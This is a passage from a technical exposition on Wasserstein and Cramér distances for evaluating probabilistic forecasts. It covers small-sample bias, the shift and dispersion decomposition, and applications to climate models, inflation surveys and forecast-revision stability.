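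The last experiment, on generative adversarial networks, is weaker evidence. These networks learn to produce images by training against a second network, called a critic. A network trained with a Wasserstein loss completed half-hidden faces in almost the same way each time, while one trained with a version of the energy distance gave varied completions. The paper suggests that biased slopes explain the lack of variety. But images are not points on a line, the two critics also differed, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of the bias.

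The paper left open whether a practical, unbiased way to minimize the Wasserstein distance exists. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) soon gave one for distributions on the line in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. They wanted a program that learns by trial and error to predict the whole distribution of its future reward. Their model represents this distribution by N values, each with probability 1/N, and training adjusts the values. They first proved that the sample Wasserstein loss is biased for this kind of model too.

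They solved this by aiming for the right quantiles directly. Among distributions with N equally likely values, the closest to G under W1 has its i-th value at G's quantile for the level (2i − 1)/(2N). If G is uniform between 0 and 10 mm and N is 4, the values are 1.25, 3.75, 6.25 and 8.75. Minimizing the expected area against four observations gives 1.59, 3.86, 6.14 and 8.41, which are closer together. At each of the four levels, the slope of the quantile loss estimated from a sample is unbiased, so training on this loss minimizes the true W1 without computing W1 on a sample. On a set of Atari games, a smoothed version of the method improved the median score by 33% over C51, the previous leading method of this kind.

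C51 keeps the values fixed and trains their probabilities. The original analysis of C51 used the Wasserstein distance, although training did not minimize it. According to *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a later analysis by Rowland and colleagues showed that the Cramér distance is the right one for methods of this type. Current forecasting models use both solutions. The weather models in the previous section train on versions of the CRPS, and Moirai-2.0 trains on quantile losses.

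### When the bias matters less

For any distribution with a finite mean, the bias disappears as the number of observations grows, but the number needed depends on G, which the evaluator does not know. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues therefore advise ranking models with a k-proper divergence whenever observations are limited. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen note that applied studies still often use divergences that are only asymptotically proper.

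A k-proper divergence or a proper score can still rank models wrongly by chance. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated outcomes from normal distributions and compared several forecasts fitted to training data. With 1,000 forecasts and outcomes, the CRPS ranked a log-normal forecast above the fitted normal one, although the normal has the right shape. With a million, it ranked the normal forecast higher. Propriety removes only the systematic part of the error, so the evaluator still needs to report the uncertainty of the scores.

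Thorarinsdottir and colleagues say that their concern may not apply to hypothesis tests. A test checks whether the area between F and the data is larger than we would expect if F were true. To find out, we draw k values from F many times and compute the area between F and each sample. Sampling adds to these simulated areas just as it adds to the real one, so the comparison is fair. The test also doesn't reward overconfidence. A forecast of exactly 5 mm always has a simulated area of 0, so an observation of 6 mm is enough to reject it.

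For large samples, theory can replace the simulation. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) describes testing as the main use of these distances in statistical inference. In *Central Limit Theorems for the Wasserstein Distance*, del Barrio, Giné and Matrán studied the limiting distribution of the area between a sample's CDF and the true one. If ∫ √(G(1 − G)) dx is finite, the distribution of √k times the area converges to a fixed limit. For a wrong forecast, the area approaches a positive number, so √k times the area grows without limit and the test eventually rejects the forecast. Similar results hold for other orders and for two samples, and *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (2025) reviews this work, including in higher dimensions. But a test does not measure how wrong a model is, because its result also depends on the sample size. It accepts many bad models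 when there are few observations and rejects nearly every real model when there are enough.

The effect of the bias also depends on whether anyone adjusts the model to reduce the area. If an engineer builds a beam model from the laws of mechanics and computes the area once, without adjusting the model, the area is too large on average, which widens the safety margin. The modified area validation metric widens it further when there are few measurements. The bias can do harm if the engineer tunes the spread of an uncertain input to make the area as small as possible. With a single measurement, the area is smallest when the spread is zero.

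Choosing between finished models has a similar effect, even if nobody tuned them. Suppose the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 10 mm, one team's model matches it exactly, and another team's model is uniform between 1 and 9 mm. With four observations, the expected area is 1.60 mm for the correct model and 1.55 mm for the narrower one. The expected Cramér distances are 0.42 mm and 0.45 mm, respectively. An agency that averaged the areas over many such comparisons would therefore prefer the narrower models.

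## Splitting the distance into shift and spread

The area alone does not show what is wrong with a forecast. When the observations are 3, 4, 5 and 8 mm, the forecast 1, 2, 6 and 10 mm has an area of 1.75 mm because it is too wide. Adding 1.75 mm to every observation gives a forecast with the same area that is too high, and subtracting it gives one that is too low. Resin and colleagues divided W1 into four parts that add up exactly to the distance, for forecasts that are too high, too low, too wide and too narrow. They divided the Cramér distance in the same way. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics lists their paper as due to appear in *Statistical Science*.

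### Comparing central intervals

The central interval with coverage c runs from the quantile at level (1 − c)/2 to the quantile at level (1 + c)/2. With c = 0.5, it contains the middle half of the probability. As c rises from 0 to 1, the interval grows from the median to the whole range, and its two ends together pass through every quantile.

For each c, let a be the lower end of the forecast's interval minus the lower end of the observations' interval, and let b be the same difference for the upper ends. By the quantile formula, W1 is the average of (|a| + |b|)/2 over all c. Resin and colleagues divide this quantity into two parts:

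- The shift is the smaller of |a| and |b| if a and b have the same sign, and zero otherwise. The forecast is too high if both are positive and too low if both are negative.
- The dispersion is |b − a|/2, half the difference between the lengths of the intervals. The forecast is too wide if b is larger than a, and too narrow if it is smaller.

The parts add up because |b − a| equals |a| + |b| when a and b have different signs, and the larger of |a| and |b| minus the smaller when a and b have the same sign. Averaging each part over c gives the four components of W1.

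If one interval lies inside the other, the whole difference counts as dispersion. Otherwise, whether or not the intervals overlap, the shift is the distance one of them has to move until one lies inside the other.

With four values on each side, there are only two intervals to compare. The middle two values bound the interval for c below 1/2, and the lowest and highest bound it for c above 1/2. The forecast 4, 6, 8, 11 has an inner interval from 6 to 8, which is disjoint from the observations' inner interval, from 4 to 5. This gives a = 2 and b = 3, so the shift is 2 and the dispersion is 0.5. The outer intervals, from 4 to 11 and from 3 to 8, overlap, with a = 1 and b = 3, so the shift and the dispersion are both 1. Averaging the inner and outer results gives a shift of 1.5 mm and a dispersion of 0.75 mm, which add up to the W1 of 2.25 mm.

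| Forecast (mm) | W1 | Too high | Too low | Too wide | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6, 10 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |
| exactly 4 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 4, 6, 8, 11 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 4.5, 4.5, 10 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 3, 4, 5, 16 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

Opposite components can both be positive because the error can change direction as the coverage grows. The forecast 1, 5, 6, 7 is too high in the middle and too low at the ends, and the forecast 1, 4.5, 4.5, 10 is too narrow in the middle and too wide at the ends. The uniform distribution from −1.6 to 1.6 is wider than the standard normal distribution for coverages up to about 80% and narrower beyond that. Their distance of 0.128 is the sum of 0.065 for being too wide and 0.063 for being too narrow.

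The "too wide" part minus the "too narrow" part equals the forecast's average distance from its median minus the observations' average distance from their median. For the forecast 1, 2, 6, 10, the difference is 3.25 − 1.5 = 1.75 mm.

### Two normal distributions

Let the forecast be N(1, 2²) and the truth N(0, 1). The distance between them is 1.167. For a coverage c, let the true interval run from −z to z. The forecast's interval then runs from 1 − 2z to 1 + 2z, so a = 1 − z and b = 1 + z. The dispersion at this coverage is z, and the shift is 1 − z as long as z is below 1.

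| Coverage | Forecast's interval | True interval | Arrangement | Shift | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.49 to 1.51 | −0.25 to 0.25 | disjoint | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 50% | −0.35 to 2.35 | −0.67 to 0.67 | overlapping | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 90% | −2.29 to 4.29 | −1.64 to 1.64 | nested | 0 | 1.64 |

The intervals are disjoint up to a coverage of 26%, partly overlap from there to 68%, and are nested beyond that. The average of z over all coverages is E|Z| for a standard normal Z, or 0.798. The average shift is 0.369, so dispersion makes up 68% of the distance, although the means differ by as much as the standard deviations do.

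For any two normal distributions, the dispersion is about 0.80 times the difference s between their standard deviations, whatever the difference between the means. The dispersion is also the area left after the shift proposed by Eça and colleagues, so the split partly addresses their objection. For ASME's beam, the dispersion is 0.07 mm for the full simulation and 0.45 mm for the single run, but the total area does not distinguish the two.

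The shift component, however, can differ from the error in the mean. Both beam models are off by 1.26 mm on average, but their shift components are about 1.2 and 0.8 mm. The shift and dispersion components add up to W1, so for a given W1, more dispersion means a smaller shift component. An engineer who wants to correct a constant error still has to look at the means.

*On the relationship between the Wasserstein distance and differences in life expectancy* (2025) applies the method to mortality, comparing ages at death in Germany in 1990 and 2019. The shift is 4.64 years and the dispersion is 1.20 years, so most of the change is a move toward later deaths. For another pair of populations, W1 is 7.33 years but the shift is only 0.01 years.

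### Intervals of different coverage

The Cramér distance can also be written in terms of quantiles. A pair of levels, u for F and v for G, is contradictory if the lower level has the higher quantile. The Cramér distance is twice the integral of |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(v)| over all contradictory pairs. If F and G are the same, there are no such pairs.

Resin and colleagues therefore compare every central interval of F with every central interval of G, including intervals with different coverage. If F and G are equal, the interval with the lower coverage always lies inside the other, so two intervals that are not nested indicate a shift. A difference in length counts as dispersion only if the interval with the lower coverage is longer. Disjoint intervals also add the gap between them to the shift.

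In the running example, the forecast's middle half runs from 2 to 6 mm, and the observations' outer interval runs from 3 to 8 mm. Neither interval contains the other, so the Cramér distance of 0.5625 mm includes a shift of 0.125 mm, which means the forecast is too low. The remaining 0.4375 mm is spread, which means the forecast is too wide. W1, which compares only intervals of equal coverage, has no shift here.

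For two normal distributions, let m be the difference between the means and ρ the square root of σ_F² + σ_G². The components are

dispersion = 2ρφ(0) − √2 φ(0)(σ_F + σ_G),

shift = m(2Φ(m/ρ) − 1) − 2ρ(φ(0) − φ(m/ρ)).

(The preprint misprints the second ρ in the shift formula as τ.) For N(1, 2²) and N(0, 1), ρ is √5, and the Cramér distance of 0.2671 consists of a shift of 0.1755 and a dispersion of 0.0916. Dispersion makes up 34% of the Cramér distance, half its share of W1.

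### When the split is unique

Any rule for dividing a distance into parts may look arbitrary, so Resin and colleagues asked which rules have four natural properties:

- Swapping F and G turns "too high" into "too low" and "too wide" into "too narrow."
- Moving F sideways does not change the dispersion.
- The forecast is too wide exactly when it has the larger scale.
- The forecast is too high exactly when it has the larger median.

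The last two properties apply to distributions from the same location-scale family, whose members differ only by a shift and a stretch. If the medians are also unique, only one division of W1 has all four properties. This is because when F is moved until the medians agree, the shift is zero and the whole remaining distance is dispersion. Moving F back does not change the dispersion, so the rest of the original distance must be shift. For the Cramér distance, the theorem also requires the distributions to be symmetric.

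This guarantee doesn't hold outside these families, and the labels can be misleading. The forecast 3, 4, 5, 16 is never below the matching observation, and its mean is 2 mm too high, but the split gives 2 mm of dispersion and no shift because the intervals have the same lower ends and are therefore nested. Resin and colleagues give a similar example, comparing a uniform distribution from −2 to 2 with one that spreads half its probability evenly from −2 to 0 and half evenly from 0 to 1. W1 is 0.25, all of it dispersion, although the means also differ by 0.25. The Cramér distance between the two distributions is half shift and half dispersion.

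### How much weight spread gets

Resin and colleagues proved that, for normal distributions, spread never has a larger share in the Cramér distance than in W1. The drop from 68% to 34% in the normal example illustrates this. When the standard deviations are nearly equal, the shift outweighs the spread in the Cramér distance once m exceeds 0.71 times s, but in W1 only once m exceeds 1.54 times s.

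The result does not hold for all symmetric distributions. In one counterexample, with large point masses at both ends, dispersion makes up about 90% of the Cramér distance and 80% of W1. (The preprint's text gives 9% and 20%, which are the shares of the shift.) Resin and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for distributions with a single peak, and report that exceptions are rare in practice.

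The decomposition also applies to Wasserstein distances of higher order, where it divides the p-th power W_p^p. A second theorem shows that the share of dispersion never falls as p rises, for any two different symmetric distributions. In the normal example, it grows from 68% at order 1 to 87% at order 2. Without symmetry, the share can fall. For two asymmetric distributions from one location-scale family, it drops from 44% at order 1 to 41% at order 2 and 38% at order 3.

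### Older splits of W2 and the CRPS

The square of W2 has a simpler split, because the mean of a squared difference is the square of its mean plus its variance:

W2² = (μ_F − μ_G)² + (σ_F − σ_G)² + 2σ_F σ_G(1 − r),

where r is the correlation between the two quantile functions. The three terms stand for location, size and shape. The shape term is zero when the distributions belong to the same location-scale family. In the running example, W2² is 3.25, of which location contributes 0.06, size 2.86 and shape 0.33.

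For N(1, 2²) and N(0, 1), this formula gives 1 for location and 1 for size, while the interval method gives 0.25 for shift and 1.75 for dispersion. Both total 2, so the balance between location and spread depends on the method as well as on the distributions. The older split is easier to interpret because its terms come from means and standard deviations. It also has a term for shape, whereas the interval method has to assign differences in shape to shift or dispersion. But the older split requires finite variances and doesn't work for W1 or the Cramér distance.

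The older split is still used. The R package waddR estimates the split's terms from 1,000 evenly spaced quantiles of each sample, according to Bioconductor's *2-Wasserstein distance calculation*. *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (2026) uses the split in a diagram for comparing models, and *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons* (2026) describes both methods.

If the second distribution is a single observation, the interval method splits the CRPS into dispersion and shift. The dispersion is the CRPS the forecast would get if the observation equaled the forecast's median, and the shift is the rest. For a forecast of 1, 2, 6 and 10 mm and an observation of 8 mm, the CRPS is 2.3125 mm, of which 1.3125 mm is dispersion and 1 mm is shift because the forecast is too low.

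Every forecast with any uncertainty is wider than a single number, so dispersion here does not show that the forecast is too wide. Even if the outcomes are standard normal and the forecast is exactly right, the expected CRPS of 0.564 contains 0.234 of dispersion and 0.330 of shift. Over many days, however, the shift of this forecast splits equally between too high and too low, so an uneven split suggests a bias.

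Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, divide the average score over many forecasts differently:

mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always issues the distribution of the whole record. The other two terms come from recalibrating the forecasts against the outcomes, under the condition that higher forecasts must still go with higher outcomes. Miscalibration is how much recalibration improves the score, and discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the whole-record distribution. None of the three terms can be negative. In the earlier example with a new μ each day, uncertainty is 0.80 for every forecaster. The ideal forecaster has no miscalibration and a discrimination of 0.23, and the climatological forecaster has zero for both.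 The sign-biased forecaster has a miscalibration of 0.59 and no discrimination, because recalibration is not allowed to reverse the order of the forecasts. Unlike shift and dispersion, which show the direction in which a forecast is wrong, this split shows whether a forecaster can tell one day from another.

### Twenty-nine climate models

Resin and colleagues tested their method on a 2020 evaluation of climate models by Thorarinsdottir and others. The evaluation compares 29 models with observed monthly maximum temperatures in Europe for June, July and August from 1979 to 2005. For each model, they computed the distance between its distribution and the empirical one in each of 136 grid cells, then averaged over the cells.

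IPSL-CM5A-MR had the lowest averages on both measures, with an area of 2.02 °C and a Cramér distance of 0.76 °C. CanESM2 had the highest, at 4.61 and 2.47 °C. For most models, one direction of shift clearly dominated, so their errors were similar across Europe. HadGEM2-ES was an exception, too warm in some cells and too cold in others. Almost all the dispersion was of the "too wide" kind.

The rankings differed mainly where models' distributions were much too wide. HadCM3 ranked 21st by area but 13th by the Cramér distance, which gives its large dispersion little weight. HadGEM2-CC and CCSM4, fourth and sixth by area, swapped places. The two distances weigh the same fault differently, so neither ranking is wrong about HadCM3. Someone who uses the model to estimate how often extreme heat occurs has reason to care about excess width, which the Cramér ranking would not show.

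Sampling could also make models look too wide, because a small sample tends to have less spread than the distribution it comes from. Suppose a forecast is uniform between 0 and 1, exactly matching the truth, and we compare it with two observations. The expected W1 is 0.229, of which 0.125 comes from the forecast looking too wide, 0.042 from it looking too narrow and 0.0625 from shift. The difference between the too-wide and too-narrow parts shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations, and 27 summers give up to 81 monthly maxima per cell. For 81 independent values from a normal distribution, the difference is below 1% of the standard deviation, far too little to explain the results for HadCM3.

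### A survey with movable answer bins

Central banks ask households how likely they think various rates of inflation are, and respondents distribute probability over given bins. In a preregistered online experiment in December 2021, Becker, Duersch and Eife showed that the answers depend on the bins by moving the usual bins up or down or changing their width. They summarized the answers by means and standard deviations from fitted curves. Resin and colleagues instead compared the average distribution under each altered design with the average distribution under the usual bins.

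| Change to the bins | W1 | Share of dispersion in W1 | Cramér distance | Share of dispersion in Cramér |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points lower | 4.556 | 60% | 0.820 | 35% |
| 4 points lower | 1.222 | 39% | 0.081 | 14% |
| 4 points higher | 0.996 | 35% | 0.068 | 12% |
| 12 points higher | 2.025 | 20% | 0.206 | 4% |
| a quarter as wide | 1.344 | 37% | 0.123 | 13% |
| half as wide | 0.859 | 91% | 0.050 | 66% |
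| twice as wide | 2.442 | 96% | 0.149 | 95% |
| four times as wide | 5.060 | 93% | 0.488 | 75% |

The answers shifted in the same direction as the bins and spread out when the bins were widened. The narrowest bins mostly produced a shift toward lower inflation. Inflation was high at the time, and a narrow set of bins ends at a low rate, so the open top bin received much of the probability that respondents gave to high inflation.

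Dispersion makes up a smaller share of the Cramér distance than of W1 for all eight designs, although these distributions are not normal and the theorem does not cover them. Doubling the width of the bins distorted the answers more than raising the bins by 12 points when measured by W1, but less when measured by the Cramér distance.

The numbers are approximate because Resin and colleagues had to spread the probability evenly inside each bin. For the open bins, they chose a cautious rule to avoid exaggerating the distances.

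### Choosing with the split in hand

The Cramér distance is the safer measure for ranking, because it is k-proper. But a team that relies on it alone may hardly notice that a model is much too wide, as the rank of HadCM3 suggests. A sensible compromise is to rank by the Cramér distance and report the four parts of W1 next to it, in millimeters or degrees. The parts can then guide repairs without affecting the ranking. Minimizing the dispersion part of W1 is a poor way to tune a model, since with few observations this again rewards too little spread.

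The parts also lack a significance test. Samples simulated from the forecast are enough to test the whole distance. Testing for dispersion alone is harder, because the hypothesis that two distributions have the same spread does not fix their locations or much of their shapes, so there is no single distribution to simulate from. Resin and colleagues leave this problem to future work and present their components as descriptive tools for now.

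## Comparing forecasts with records and with one another

To compare a year of forecasts with a year of observations, we average the CDFs of the forecasts and measure the area between the result and the empirical CDF of the observations. This discards the dates, so neither the area nor its division into shift and spread depends on which forecast belonged to which day. The weather model that Ferson and colleagues imagined, which predicts summer temperatures in winter, has exactly the right distribution over the year, so its area is zero.

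### Four days in two seasons

Suppose a record consists of two winter days, with 2 and 6 °C, and two summer days, with 18 and 22 °C. Four forecasters issue a distribution for each day:

- The seasonal forecaster gives probability 1/2 each to 2 and 6 in winter, and to 18 and 22 in summer.
- The reversed forecaster issues the summer forecast in winter and the winter forecast in summer.
- The long-run forecaster gives probability 1/4 to each of the four temperatures every day.
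- The certain forecaster says exactly 4 in winter and exactly 20 in summer.

The table gives W1 for the whole record, the average W1 over individual seasons, the average W1 over individual days, and the mean CRPS, all in °C.

| Forecaster | W1, whole record | W1, by season | W1, by day | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reversed | 0 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Long-run | 0 | 8 | 9 | 4.5 |
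| Certain | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Over the whole record, W1 does not distinguish the first three forecasters and ranks the certain forecaster last. The mean CRPS ranks the certain forecaster second and the reversed one last by a wide margin.

Splitting the record into groups never lowers the average W1. The area between two averaged CDFs is at most the average of the separate areas, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel when we average the CDFs first. A large pooled distance is therefore good evidence that the individual forecasts are wrong, but a pooled distance of zero is weak evidence that they are right.

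Computing W1 separately for each season reveals the faults of the reversed and long-run forecasters. Smaller groups would restore more of the pairing between forecasts and days, but with few observations per group, W1 favors forecasts with too little spread. With one day per group, the certain forecaster ties with the seasonal one, and would beat it if temperatures varied continuously. The mean CRPS avoids this problem because it compares each forecast with the observation from its own day and is proper even for a single observation.

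### The area under a marginal calibration plot

Gneiting and colleagues check marginal calibration by comparing the average forecast with the record of outcomes. For T days with forecasts F₁ to F_T, they plot the difference

(F₁(x) + … + F_T(x))/T − Ĝ(x)

against x, where Ĝ is the empirical CDF of the T outcomes. If this marginal calibration plot has a height of 0.03 at 10 mm, the forecasts gave rainfall of at most 10 mm an average probability 3 percentage points higher than its observed frequency.

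W1 between the average forecast and the record is the area between the curve and the horizontal axis, with the parts below the axis counted as positive. Gneiting and colleagues also plot the difference between the quantile functions at each level, and the area under the absolute value of that curve is W1 too. The plots also show at which values the forecasts go wrong, which W1 alone does not.

They tested the plot on 10,000 simulated days of the earlier example, in which each day has a new, randomly drawn mean μ. Besides the ideal and the climatological forecaster, two others know μ but issue distorted forecasts. The "unfocused" forecaster mixes the right distribution in equal parts with a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random. "Hamill's" forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised a similar example in 2001, picks one of three wrong forecasts at random each day: one too high by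 1/2, one too low by 1/2, and one with a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

We can calculate W1 for an unlimited number of days from these definitions. The average forecasts of the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster are symmetric and too wide, so for each forecaster W1 is the expected absolute value under the average forecast minus the expected absolute value under the distribution of outcomes.

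| Forecaster | W1 to the long-run distribution | Mean CRPS in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 0.107 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 0.135 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 0 | 0.78 |

The plots were consistent with these distances. The curves for the ideal and climatological forecasters stayed close to zero, and the other two showed forecasts that were too spread out on average. The pooled probability integral transform values were nearly uniform for all four forecasters, so checking marginal calibration revealed two faults that the transform missed.

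The W1 column is misleading as a ranking, however. Hamill's forecaster and the unfocused forecaster use the day's information and do much better day by day than the climatological forecaster, who ignores it and gets a perfect pooled W1 of zero. An evaluator who wanted the lowest pooled W1 would advise them to ignore that information too. Gneiting and colleagues recommend choosing the sharpest, or most concentrated, forecasts among those that are calibrated. In the simulation, the middle 90% of the climatological forecast was 4.65 wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal one.

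### Fifteen climate models

A climate model's temperatures are not paired with the recorded ones, so comparing only the two distributions loses no information about pairing. The model produces its own sequence of weather, and its summer of 1976 is not meant to match the real one. It predicts only how often each temperature occurs over many years.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues ranked 15 climate models in this way, using the hottest temperature of each year from 1961 to 1990. They divided a region covering most of Europe into 154 grid boxes, compared the 30 simulated maxima in each box with the 30 from the record, and averaged the distances over the boxes. Keeping the boxes separate matters for the same reason as keeping the seasons separate. If they had pooled the data from all the boxes, a model that was too hot in Finland and too cool in Spain could have matched the overall distribution.

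The study used the Cramér distance, which is proper for 30 observations, and the squared difference between the means, rather than W1. The two measures gave similar rankings, which suggests that much of the difference between the models was in the average maximum.

The record itself is uncertain because weather stations do not cover every grid box. Climate scientists therefore use re-analyses, in which a weather model combines historical observations into a complete map for each day. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues used two, ERA-40 from ECMWF and NCEP-1 from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. The two disagreed most near coasts, especially around the Mediterranean and on the eastern shore of the Baltic Sea. The distance between the two re-analyses serves as a benchmark, since a climate model can hardly be expected to match the record better than they match each other.

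Three models reached this benchmark: ECHAM5/MPI-OM from Germany's Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, GFDL-CM2.1 from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, and MRI-CGCM2.3.2 from Japan's Meteorological Research Institute. The Japanese model's grid was coarser than that of the re-analyses, so a finer grid does not explain the three models' success.

The benchmark is useful but is not an exact limit. A model could do better by falling between the two re-analyses. If its CDF were halfway between theirs, its Cramér distance from each would be a quarter of their distance from each other. A perfect model could also do worse, because the two re-analyses describe the same 30 summers, while a climate model simulates 30 different summers that vary by chance. If the yearly maxima in a box are normal with a standard deviation of 2 °C and independent from year to year, two samples of 30 from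 the same distribution have an expected Cramér distance of 0.075 °C and an expected W1 of nearly 0.7 °C.

The ranking also uses one simulation per model and compares each box separately. A model could get every box right and still be wrong about how often heat waves strike both Spain and France in the same year. The later evaluation of 29 newer models, which Resin and colleagues split into shift and spread, also compares each box separately.

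### How much a forecast changes between issue dates

W1 can also compare two forecasts. Suppose a weather service forecasts Sunday's rain on Thursday and revises the forecast on Friday. The W1 distance between the two forecasts is the size of the revision in millimeters. By the dual formula, it is also the largest possible change in expected loss for any user whose loss changes by at most one unit per millimeter of rain.

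Forecast revisions can be expensive for someone who has already ordered supplies or scheduled staff. They also annoy people. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus reported that one forecaster smoothed his forecasts because more accurate but jumpy ones would drive his customers crazy.

Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, use a simulation to show that scoring forecasts against the outcome can miss this problem entirely. In the simulation, a shopkeeper sells a perishable product and receives forecasts of demand three, two and one periods ahead. Each forecast is an equal mixture of the true distribution and a wrong one, which is off by about 8 units in the first forecast, 4 in the second and 2 in the third. The wrong distribution stays on the same side of the truth if the forecaster is stable and switches sides at every revision if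 the forecaster is unstable.

The two forecasters have practically the same mean CRPS at each stage (2.91, then 1.43 or 1.44, then 0.83), but they differ in the W1 distance between successive forecasts.

| Revision | W1, stable | W1, unstable |
|---|---|---|
| From three periods ahead to two | 2 | 6 |
| From two periods ahead to one | 1 | 3 |
| From three periods ahead to one, directly | 3 | 3 |

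Half of the probability moves, so a move from 8 too high to 4 too high gives a distance of 4/2 = 2, and one from 8 too high to 4 too low gives 12/2 = 6. The triangle inequality helps interpret the last row, because the separate revisions must add up to at least the direct distance of 3. The stable forecaster's add up to exactly 3, while the unstable forecaster's add up to 9, so 6 of those units are back-and-forth movement.

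In the simulation, late orders cost more and cancellations carry a penalty. The stable forecasts raised the shopkeeper's average profit by 0.8% to 3.5%, depending on the profit margin and the ordering strategy. If the shopkeeper waited for the last forecast before ordering, the profits were equal. The gains are modest and depend on costs that Van Belle and colleagues chose, but one would not have predicted any difference from the CRPS.

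### Two ways to measure a revision

Forecasters have long measured instability, mostly with single numbers such as the ensemble mean. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. One of the earliest examples is a "jumpiness index" that Zsoter and colleagues applied to ensembles from ECMWF and the UK's Met Office. They found only a weak relation between the jumpiness of forecasts and their error. If a forecast keeps the same mean but alternates between a narrow and a wide distribution, a distance between whole distributions detects the change, while an index based on the mean does not.

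For this purpose, Ma and colleagues add a Cramér-type distance to a score for accuracy. They trained seasonal time series models on hourly data with this combined score and compared them with the same kind of model fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method. The forecasts became more stable, with the variance among forecasts for the same hour falling by 15.8%. The mean squared error rose by 3.9% for forecasts one hour ahead but fell by up to about 6% for forecasts three or more hours ahead.

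The choice between the Cramér distance and W1 matters here because the Cramér distance violates the triangle inequality. In the shopkeeper example, the stable forecaster's two revisions have Cramér distances of 0.53 and 0.18, which add up to 0.71, while the distance directly from the first forecast to the last is 1.03. A forecaster judged by the sum of the Cramér distances can therefore lower the penalty by spreading one revision over several small steps. Under W1, a revision in one direction has the same total distance whether it is made in one step or in ten. Users who dislike sudden changes may prefer the Cramér distance, but a forecaster who already has the news should not be rewarded for releasing it slowly.

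### Trading accuracy for stability

Van Belle and colleagues built W1 into the training of a forecasting model. Their neural network outputs a complete quantile function for each future period, made of 30 straight pieces. During training, it forecasts the same periods from two successive issue dates, and the loss is

(1 − λ) × (average CRPS) + λ × (average W1 between the two forecasts),

where λ is between 0 and 1. They divide both terms by the typical change in a series from one period to the next, so that series with different units count equally.

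The first test of the method used 48,000 monthly series from business, economics and demography, with forecasts up to six months ahead from 13 issue dates. The second used daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products, with forecasts up to 14 days ahead from 15 issue dates. The table shows how much W1 fell for a given loss of accuracy, compared with the same network trained on the CRPS alone.

| Increase in CRPS | Fall in W1, monthly series | Fall in W1, Walmart sales |
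|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% | 60% |
| 1% | 30% | 65% |
| 2.5% | 45% | 78% |
| 5% | 57% | 86% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |

The first steps toward stable forecasts reduce accuracy only a little, but later steps reduce it more and more. Stabilizing is more useful for forecasts of single-product sales because recent data help less in predicting them. Keeping the first forecast for each period without revising it increased the CRPS by 4.3% for the Walmart sales, compared with 29.2% for the monthly series.

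A simpler method leaves the model unchanged and averages the quantile functions of each new forecast and the previous one at every level. If the previous forecast has weight w, W1 between it and the average is exactly 1 − w times W1 between it and the new forecast. As w varies, the average follows the path between two forecasts that Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin describe, on which every quantile moves in a straight line. If each new forecast is averaged with the last published one, w = 1 means never revising. At low and moderate stability, the trained model was slightly better than averaging on the monthly series, and the two were about equal on the Walmart sales. At very high stability, averaging was better. With λ = 0.875, the trained model's CRPS was 47% worse on the monthly series, and its forecasts still changed a little.

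Training has the advantage that it can target part of the distribution. A shop that orders enough stock to meet demand 95% of the time needs a stable upper tail more than a stable median. Van Belle and colleagues weight each level u in the integral for W1 by (2u − 1)², so that the tails count most. On the monthly series, for a 1% increase in CRPS, this weighting reduced instability in the tails by 51%, compared with 40% under the unweighted penalty, but it also reduced tail accuracy more.

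In this stability term, W1 compares two of the network's own forecasts, whose quantile functions are both known in full, so the small-sample bias of W1 toward narrow forecasts does not arise. The observations enter the loss only through the CRPS, which is proper.

The combined loss is not proper, however, because it penalizes the revisions an honest forecaster has to make when news arrives. In the example where nature draws μ each day, suppose a forecaster first issues the long-run distribution, then learns μ and issues the right one. The average W1 between the two forecasts is 0.86. The climatological forecaster never revises and so has a W1 of 0, but has a mean CRPS of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the forecaster who learns μ. If we score the second forecast with weights 1 − λ on the CRPS and λ on W1, never revising beats honest revision once λ exceeds 0.21. The right λ depends on how much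 revisions harm the user, which we cannot determine from the forecast data alone.

### Rain maps and survey answers

Two other studies from 2026 use W1 alongside measures sensitive to different errors. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Video Diffusion for Satellite-based High-Dynamical-Fidelity Precipitation (HiDFiP) Field Generation*, trained a model to turn satellite estimates of rain and about 40 weather variables into half-hourly rain maps like those from ground radar. They tested it on a year of data from the southeastern United States. They pooled the rain rates from all locations and times and used W1 to compare the model's distribution with the radar's.

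W1 was only 0.0026 mm per hour for the full model, partly because most places are dry most of the time and correct forecasts of zero rain lower the average. When Li and colleagues removed temperature and related variables from the inputs, W1 rose more than fivefold, to 0.0142 mm per hour, and the CRPS rose by 8%. The errors in the storms' direction and displacement fell by about 5%. W1 thus showed a loss of realism in the rain rates that the motion scores did not.

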